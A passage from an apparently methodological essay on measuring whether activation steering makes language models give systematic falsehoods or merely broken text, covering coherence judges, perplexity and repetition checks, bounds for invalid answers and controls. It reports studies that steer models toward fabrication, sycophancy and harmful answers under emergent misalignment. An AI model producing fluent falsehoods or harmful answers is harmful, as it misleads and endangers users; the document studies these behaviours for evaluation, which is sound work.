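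They then steered through these heads alone and compared the trait scores they could reach with those from the usual method, keeping coherence at 80 or more. For humour in Qwen, starting from neutral prompts, the average trait score was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the usual method. Steering through the heads did best in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. If the judge had mainly been lowering scores because of the personas' content, equally humorous answers should have lost about as much coherence under either method.

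The collapse in coherence was therefore mostly real, but the model's knowledge was not necessarily intact. The coherence test used open-ended answers generated with random sampling, often with a persona prompt. The MMLU test used greedy decoding and probably required only a letter, so a stable score doesn't show that the steered model could still state a fact in a sentence.

The hallucination persona is the hardest to interpret. Only its MMLU score did not stay stable, so its vector may have damaged knowledge or pushed the model towards wrong options. Its coherence score could also fall because the text broke down or because the judge penalised the invented facts. Rating its outputs again without the clause about hallucinations in the judge's prompt would separate these two explanations.

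### Coherent reasoning, wrong answer

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, compared coherence with accuracy on the same responses. They studied Goodfire's Auto Steer, which turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's sparse-autoencoder features. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with 14 such requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects. The models had to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer.

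GPT-4o-mini rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 using a rubric that covers only clear ideas, organisation, wording and grammar. The rubric does not mention truth, and it restricts the judge to those four criteria. An empty reply, random words or a memorised off-topic passage gets 1.

| Method | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No behaviour requested | 4.6 | 64.1% | 4.9 | 85.5% |
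| Request in the prompt | 4.6 | 66.2% | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 2.2 | 46.3% | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Auto Steer and prompt | 2.5 | 52.9% | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered both coherence and accuracy, which suggests general damage. Across individual responses, however, the two correlated at only 0.302 for the 8B model and 0.307 for the 70B model. A linear relationship with coherence therefore accounts for about 9% (the squared correlation) of the variation in whether answers were right.

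Many coherent answers can be wrong even when the correlation between coherence and correctness is 0.30. Suppose a study has 100 coherent and 100 incoherent responses. If 65 of the coherent ones and 35 of the incoherent ones are correct, the correlation is 0.30, yet more than a third of the coherent responses are wrong.

The real data look similar. Responses rated 5 for coherence were right 70% to 90% of the time, and those rated near 1 were still right 30% to 35% of the time. Even without a request or steering, the 8B model averaged 4.6 for coherence while getting 36% of its answers wrong.

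The correlation between coherence and true answers may be even weaker, because part of it comes from responses that gave no readable answer. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag, and they note that such responses were usually incoherent.

This scoring also affects the lowest accuracies. When Auto Steer made the 8B model "educational", accuracy fell to 24.7% and coherence to 1.7. Guessing among four options would give 25%, but if many responses had no answer, the model may have done better than chance on those that did.

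A vector that caused systematic falsehood could make coherence and accuracy negatively correlated. This would happen if nearly all the readable answers were false and the broken ones occasionally contained the right letter. The correlation of about 0.30 is for Auto Steer at its default strength, so it is not a sound basis for predicting accuracy from coherence under other vectors.

### Checks against human readers

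Bhalla and colleagues' coherence ratings correlated well with human ratings, but Luikham found the judge too lenient on damaged text. Izawa and colleagues tested an easier task, showing three people pairs of steered texts and asking which text was more coherent. In each of the 60 pairs, the judge had scored one text above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The people agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

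The readers agreed with the judge 100% of the time for the sycophantic, humorous and passionate personas, 90% for hallucination, and 80% for evil and loser. This supports using the judge to find severe breakdown, but it is little evidence for or against a cut-off of 50 or 80, since no text in the test scored between 30 and 80. The readers also noticed that incoherent text often used capitals throughout and had few line breaks, especially in the three personas with perfect agreement, so they may have relied partly on these obvious signs.

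The hallucination pairs, in which both texts had a high hallucination score, are the most relevant here. People usually agreed with the judge on which text was more coherent. This suggests that the judge can tell coherent fabrication from incoherent fabrication, but there were only ten pairs.

Rajaram and colleagues tested a wider range of texts. They took 600 answers, 100 of them unsteered, from across the scale used by their judge, GPT-4o-mini. Crowd workers compared pairs of answers to the same question, with ten judgements per pair. Rajaram and colleagues report a strong correlation between the workers' choices and the judge's scores but give no coefficient. The task was about grammar and coherence, so it did not test how the judge or the workers treated false statements.

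Sprejer and colleagues did not compare their judge's ratings with human ratings, which they list as a limitation. They adapted their rubric from earlier work in which GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with human ones. But they shortened the rubric's descriptions, merged two of its levels and used a different model, so the earlier result may not apply to their judge.

None of these checks compares fluent true answers with fluent false ones. A researcher could easily make this comparison by giving the judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as the Canberra and Sydney sentences. If the false versions score much lower, the judge is measuring truth as well as coherence. The pairs should include obscure facts and common misconceptions, since the judge may detect only some of the errors.

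### When a low trait score means broken text

Trait scores need coherence scores beside them because weak steering and broken text can both make a trait seem rare. Cao and colleagues report both scores in a study of emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful in unrelated situations. They steered Qwen3.5-27B with a vector derived from such training and gave it 313 harmful requests. They counted a response as misaligned only if it was harmful and scored above 50 for coherence.

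| Steering strength (α) | Harmful and coherent | Coherent | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 100% | 94.1 |
| 3 | 12.8% | 20.1% | 26.4 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3 |

The misaligned share peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and was close to zero at both 1 and 5. At 1, every response was coherent and only one was harmful. At 5, the share was low because only four responses were coherent, not because the model had become safe again. At 3, the overall share was 12.8%, but 40 of the 63 coherent responses were harmful.

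Cao and colleagues also tested a vector from training on secure code. It produced no harmful responses. Because all but one of its 613 responses on two benchmarks were coherent, this result is good evidence that the vector did not cause harmful behaviour.

A study of falsehood could likewise report the share of answers that are both false and coherent, but only if the judge scores coherence without regard to truth. A judge that gives fabrications lower coherence scores would exclude some of the answers the study is meant to count.

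## Combining the signals into a test

No single metric separates systematic falsehood from degeneration, but the two failures produce different patterns across several metrics. Suppose a researcher gives a steered model 200 statements, half of them true, and asks it to label each one "True" or "False" and explain its answer in a sentence. The table shows what to expect if nearly all the outputs are of one kind. Asterisks mark readings that researchers have measured, mostly on unsteered models. The rest follow from the formulas and definitions.

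| Outputs | Perplexity under the unsteered model | Rep-4 | Self-BLEU | Length | Valid-answer rate | Accuracy of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Normal* | Normal* | Normal | Normal | High | Above chance* |
| Fluent falsehood | Normal or slightly high | Normal | Normal | Normal | High | Below chance* |
| Exact loops | Low* | High* | High if outputs share a loop, otherwise low | Often at the limit* | Low | Too few to test |
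| Word salad | High* | Low* | Low | Varies | Low | Too few to test |
| Truncation | Unstable, or undefined if empty | Low or undefined | Unstable | Short | Low, unless the answer comes first | Too few to test |
| One fixed reply | Normal | Normal | 1 | Constant | High for "False", zero for "I don't know" | At chance* for "False" |

The perplexity and repetition readings come from Guo and colleagues' tests of overlong text from diffusion models, so only the direction of each difference applies to steered language models. The lowest perplexity was 1.36, for text from their smallest model, and 42.6% of the four-word runs in that text were repeats.

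In one variant of the smallest model, perplexity was 1.72 but only 15.3% of four-word runs were repeats. The text had little variety, with a unigram entropy of just 0.55. The repetition rate may be low because the program assigns a rate of zero to texts of fewer than four words, and a long string without spaces may count as one word. A lower limit on perplexity would catch such outputs even where a repetition limit misses them.

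The accuracy readings come from Campbell and colleagues' honest and lying prompts, and from Jayabahu's game, where the strongly steered model always gave the same answer. Fluent falsehoods and true answers differ clearly only in accuracy, the last column.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Set the limits on unsteered outputs. Collect unsteered answers to the same questions, with the same prompt, decoding settings and length limit. Choose limits for length, repetition and perplexity before looking at any steered output.
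2. Check length and repetition. Flag outputs that are empty, unusually short or cut off, and those with a high rep-4 in the whole text or in any window. Compute self-BLEU across questions, or count identical replies, to find stock answers.
3. Apply an upper and a lower perplexity limit to each output, and report how many fall outside each one.
4. Judge validity without regard to truth. Ask a judge whether the reply calls the statement true, calls it false or does neither. The judge doesn't need the answer key, and its instructions should not mention hallucinations, for the reason given earlier.
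5. Test accuracy against chance. Compare the valid answers with the key, keep every question in the total, and report true and false statements separately.

The limits in the first step should be loose, because several checks together flag more sound text than any one of them. If length, repetition and perplexity each flag 5% of unsteered answers, together they could flag up to 15%. Limits that each flag 1% are safer but take more data to estimate. With 200 unsteered outputs, only two would lie beyond each limit, so sampling every question several times is better.

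*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) tested whether steering could serve as a watermark. Its results show why the third step needs two limits and why they should apply to single outputs. The size of each push was a fixed share, α, of the length of the current activation. The table gives the perplexity of steered text divided by that of unsteered text for Qwen3-1.7B, both scored by the unsteered model.

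| Direction | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.15 | Too broken to score |
| Sentiment | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Random | 0.97 | 1.46 | 5,834 | Too broken to score | 3,549 |

Formality steering at first lowered perplexity, which Pletenev attributes to more generic phrasing. At α = 0.6 the perplexity ratio was 1.15, which looks harmless, but one completion in ten had collapsed into a loop. One of these loops repeated variations on "singular and singularly". Scoring with a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a ratio of 1.13, so the result did not depend on using the unsteered version of the same model as the scorer.

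Pletenev measures distance from normal in both directions:

d = |log(PPL steered / PPL unsteered)|

This is better than an upper limit alone, but it still uses one perplexity figure for the whole setting. By this measure, the setting with loops (d = 0.14) was closer to normal than formality at α = 0.4 (d = 0.33), where at most 5% of completions had collapsed. Pletenev therefore added a second rule, excluding any setting where more than 5% of completions are empty or have fewer than half their 4-grams distinct. This rule removed the setting with loops.

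Other studies use weaker checks. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) selects the steering strength with the largest effect, provided that perplexity is below 100 and judged fluency is at least half the unsteered level. Text stuck in a loop would easily meet the perplexity condition. The study also computed repetition rates, which detect loops with little compute, but left them out of its main results because they capture only shallow properties of the text.

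### A sweep on 200 questions

Suppose the researcher runs the true/false test without steering and at three strengths. The numbers are invented.

| Steering strength (α) | Valid answers | Correct | Correct, out of all 200 | Correct, out of valid answers | Bounds on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 190 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 192 | 23 | 11.5% | 12.0% | 11.5% to 15.5% |
| 8 | 90 | 45 | 22.5% | 50% | 22.5% to 77.5% |
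| 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5% | 50% | 1.5% to 98.5% |

Measured over all 200 questions, raw accuracy makes the model look most false at strength 12, where it answered hardly any of them. A binomial test on the raw scores would put all three steered settings far below chance. The same mistake made Zolfaghari's looping outputs look significantly false.

The last column avoids guessing what the invalid outputs would have said. It counts them first as all wrong, then as all right. With c correct answers, v valid answers and n questions,

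lowest accuracy = c / n

highest accuracy = (c + n − v) / n

A finding of systematic falsehood requires the score to be below chance even when every invalid answer is counted as correct. With three steered settings, the Bonferroni correction lowers a 5% significance threshold to about 1.7%, which a score of 84 or fewer out of 200 meets. At strength 4, the 23 correct and 8 invalid answers add up to 31, well below 84. The totals are 155 at strength 8 and 197 at strength 12, so neither setting supports a finding of systematic falsehood.

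The test checks whether the model gives clear false answers to significantly more than half of all the questions. The share is 84.5% at strength 4, 22.5% at strength 8 and 1.5% at strength 12.

The unsteered answers add to the case at strength 4. The steered model gave 169 clear wrong answers, and the unsteered model was wrong on only 10 questions, so steering turned at least 159 right answers into wrong ones. The researcher should still calculate the bounds separately for true and false statements. If the steered model got 12 of the true statements and 11 of the false ones right, counting all eight invalid outputs as correct in either group would raise its accuracy there to at most 20%, and a preference for one word could not produce such low scores in both groups.

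At strength 8 the result is inconclusive. The valid answers look like guesses, but the other 110 outputs could hide almost anything.

Medical researchers use similar bounds when patients drop out of a trial. *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data* (Jakobsen, Gluud and colleagues, 2017) describes two calculations for comparing two groups. The first assumes that every missing patient in one group did well and every missing patient in the other did badly. The second reverses this. If both lead to the same conclusion, the missing data do not matter much.

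They also give two rules of thumb. Researchers may ignore missing outcomes if less than about 5% are missing and no particular kind of patient is likely to be missing. If more than about 40% are missing, a trial's results can only suggest hypotheses. In the invented sweep, 4% of answers are missing at strength 4, 55% at strength 8 and 97% at strength 12. A steering study should report the bounds even when few answers are missing, because the model may well fail on particular kinds of question.

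### The bias from discarding broken outputs

Discarding broken outputs seems natural, since a loop is neither true nor false. Statisticians call the medical version of this problem "truncation by death". *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* gives the example of researchers who want to measure patients' quality of life a year after a trial begins, but the measure is undefined for patients who have died.

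Comparing only the survivors can give the wrong answer. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* describes a hypothetical trial of knee surgery in which surgery raises the risk of death. If people's characteristics affect both their survival and their knee pain, the survivors in the two groups will differ in those characteristics, and a difference in pain may not be an effect of surgery. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn more generally that researchers distort an estimated effect when they drop observations based on something the treatment could have changed. The warning applies to steering because steering can change whether an output is readable.

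This bias alone can push accuracy below chance. Suppose a vector makes a model say "False" whenever it gives a readable answer, and the text breaks down on 20 of 100 true statements and 80 of 100 false ones. The valid answers are then wrong on 80 true statements and right on 20 false ones, so their accuracy is 20%, even though the model gave the same answer every time. The bounds over all 200 statements run from 10% to 60%. This range includes 50%, so it correctly leaves open whether accuracy is below chance.

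Averaging the accuracy on true and false statements would also expose this model, because the result would be 50%. But averaging can't remove every bias. If steering mostly broke the replies to easy questions, most of the remaining answers would be to questions the unsteered model also got wrong.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied how strongly different features must be steered to make models refuse requests. They removed an output if it had fewer than five tokens, if one token occurred more than 15 times in a row, or if its perplexity under the unsteered model exceeded e⁵, about 148. At one layer this removed about 24% of the data. If steering degraded short refusals less than long answers, the filter would remove more of the answers, and the refusal rate among the remaining outputs would rise even without any new refusals.

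The filter also passes loops on phrases of two or more tokens, because no single token repeats many times in a row and the perplexity is low. In a true/false test, it would reject the one-word answer "False". The share of invalid outputs also matters. If 24% of 200 outputs were invalid, the model would pass the test above only if it gave at most 36 correct answers.

An accuracy score can change completely depending on whether unreadable answers are counted. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test on which Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were right, so its accuracy was 100% of readable answers or 0.2% of all questions. Its true accuracy could be anywhere between those figures, so the test showed almost nothing about what the model knew.

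It is safer to keep every prompt in the total, as Cao and colleagues did. *Genesis Steering* counts a change in behaviour only if the new response is not degenerate, and also reports the share of prompts whose responses degenerated at one or more steering strengths.

### Answers that end in a loop

Some replies need two labels. If a model writes "False. The capital of Australia is Sydney" and then repeats "Sydney" until it reaches the length limit, the researcher should record both that the reply contains an answer and that the text degenerates.

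The researcher can then calculate the bounds twice. Suppose 30 of the 192 valid answers at strength 4 ended in loops, and 3 of those 30 were correct. Counting the 30 as valid gives bounds of 11.5% to 15.5%, as before. Counting them as invalid leaves 162 clean answers, 20 of them correct, and gives bounds of 10% to 29%. Both results support systematic falsehood, so the conclusion does not depend on how the researcher classifies the mixed replies. If the results disagreed, the researcher could claim only that the model often began with a false answer.

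The program that extracts answers may hide such cases. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tracked validity and length while steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, stated an opinion and asked for "YES" or "NO" with an explanation. Each topic appeared twice with opposite opinions, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". The steering vector was the difference of means between disagreement and agreement.

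Buchan tested eight steering strengths from 0 to 4.0. The share of valid responses stayed above 88% up to 2.0, and average response length did not decline systematically over that range. At 4.0 the valid share fell below 68%. Buchan treated this as collapse and left that strength out of the main analysis.

At a strength of 2.0, agreement on topics where the model had originally agreed with both sides fell from 93% to 9%, while agreement with well-established facts fell by about a fifth, to 72%. Invalid responses can't explain this difference. Even if they were all counted as agreement on the sycophantic topics and as disagreement on the facts, agreement would be at most about 20% on the sycophantic topics and at least 63% on the facts.

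The steered model therefore affirmed true statements less often, but it did not systematically give false answers. Its rate of agreement with well-known falsehoods was below 6% on every topic before steering and did not change at 2.0. Balanced accuracy on the factual statements was thus at least about 83%. The vector pushed the model towards "NO", which is correct only for false statements, so a test with only true statements would have made it look like a vector for falsehood.

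The validity figures are weaker evidence about the quality of the whole text. Buchan's program looked for an answer only in the first three sentences, so a reply that began with "NO" and then looped would have counted as valid. A stable average length does not rule this out, since a loop can be as long as a normal explanation. Measuring repetition in each reply would have tested for looping directly.

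### Controls

**A random vector of equal size** shows how much of an effect comes from pushing the activations in any direction. In Buchan's study, a random direction produced a gap of only 7.3 percentage points between the effects on sycophantic and factual agreement, compared with 74.6 for the real direction. Luikham's random vectors had a larger effect, making 35% of fabricated answers honest, compared with 86% to 97% for the real vectors.

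Vectors of equal size don't necessarily do equal damage. Luikham's random vectors barely raised perplexity, while Pletenev's random direction ruined Qwen's text at α = 0.4, where the formality and sentiment vectors left perplexity close to normal or below it. Comparison with a single random vector could therefore make a real one look unusually damaging or unusually harmless. A study should use several random vectors, as Luikham did with six, and compare them with the real vector both at equal size and at similar valid-answer rates.

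**A prompt to answer falsely.** The researcher should also tell the unsteered model to give false answers. If it scores far below chance, the questions can detect systematic falsehood in this model, and its answers show what length and perplexity to expect from fluent lies. If it doesn't, the control is uninformative, and a steered score near chance is hard to interpret. This is a risk with small models, since Campbell and colleagues found that lying prompts that worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 tended to perform poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

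**Matched lengths.** Steering can make responses longer or shorter. In Herbster and colleagues' compassion experiment on Llama, adding a vector at every token made responses much longer. On Qwen3.6-27B, steered responses were far shorter than those of the unsteered, well-behaved model, which averaged several hundred tokens. They compared only the first 50 tokens of each response, which is fair for perplexity, but researchers should still check the full text for loops. Pletenev instead selected steered and unsteered texts of similar length and found that the detector separated them about as well as before, so length did not explain the detector's success.

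The test needs a fine sweep of steering strengths, because collapse can be sudden and a coarse sweep may miss the range where the model's output is fluent but false. Buchan tested nothing between 2.0 and 4.0, so the point of collapse is unknown. *Genesis Steering* tested every whole-number strength, up to 12 for harmful prompts and 8 for benign ones.

*Genesis Steering* counts a prompt as changed if any steering strength changes the response. This suits its aim, which is to find out whether a vector can change a response at all. In a test of falsehood, the same rule would give the model up to a dozen chances to get each question wrong. The researcher should use half of the questions to choose one strength, then test that strength on the other half.

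A steering vector that passes on true/false questions may not work in open-ended writing. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting changes to its own programming. The model authorised a change to a more formal tone when the prompt listed two choices, but when the choices were removed, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

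They also tested the hallucination vector of Panickssery and colleagues, which had raised the probability of hallucinated options in multiple-choice tests. On open-ended prompts, they measured the probability the steered model assigned to truthful and untruthful replies written by GPT-4, and saw no clear rise for the untruthful ones. Because GPT-4 wrote the replies, this does not show what Llama would have written. But it is a good reason to repeat the factual questions without answer options and apply the same checks to the model's replies.
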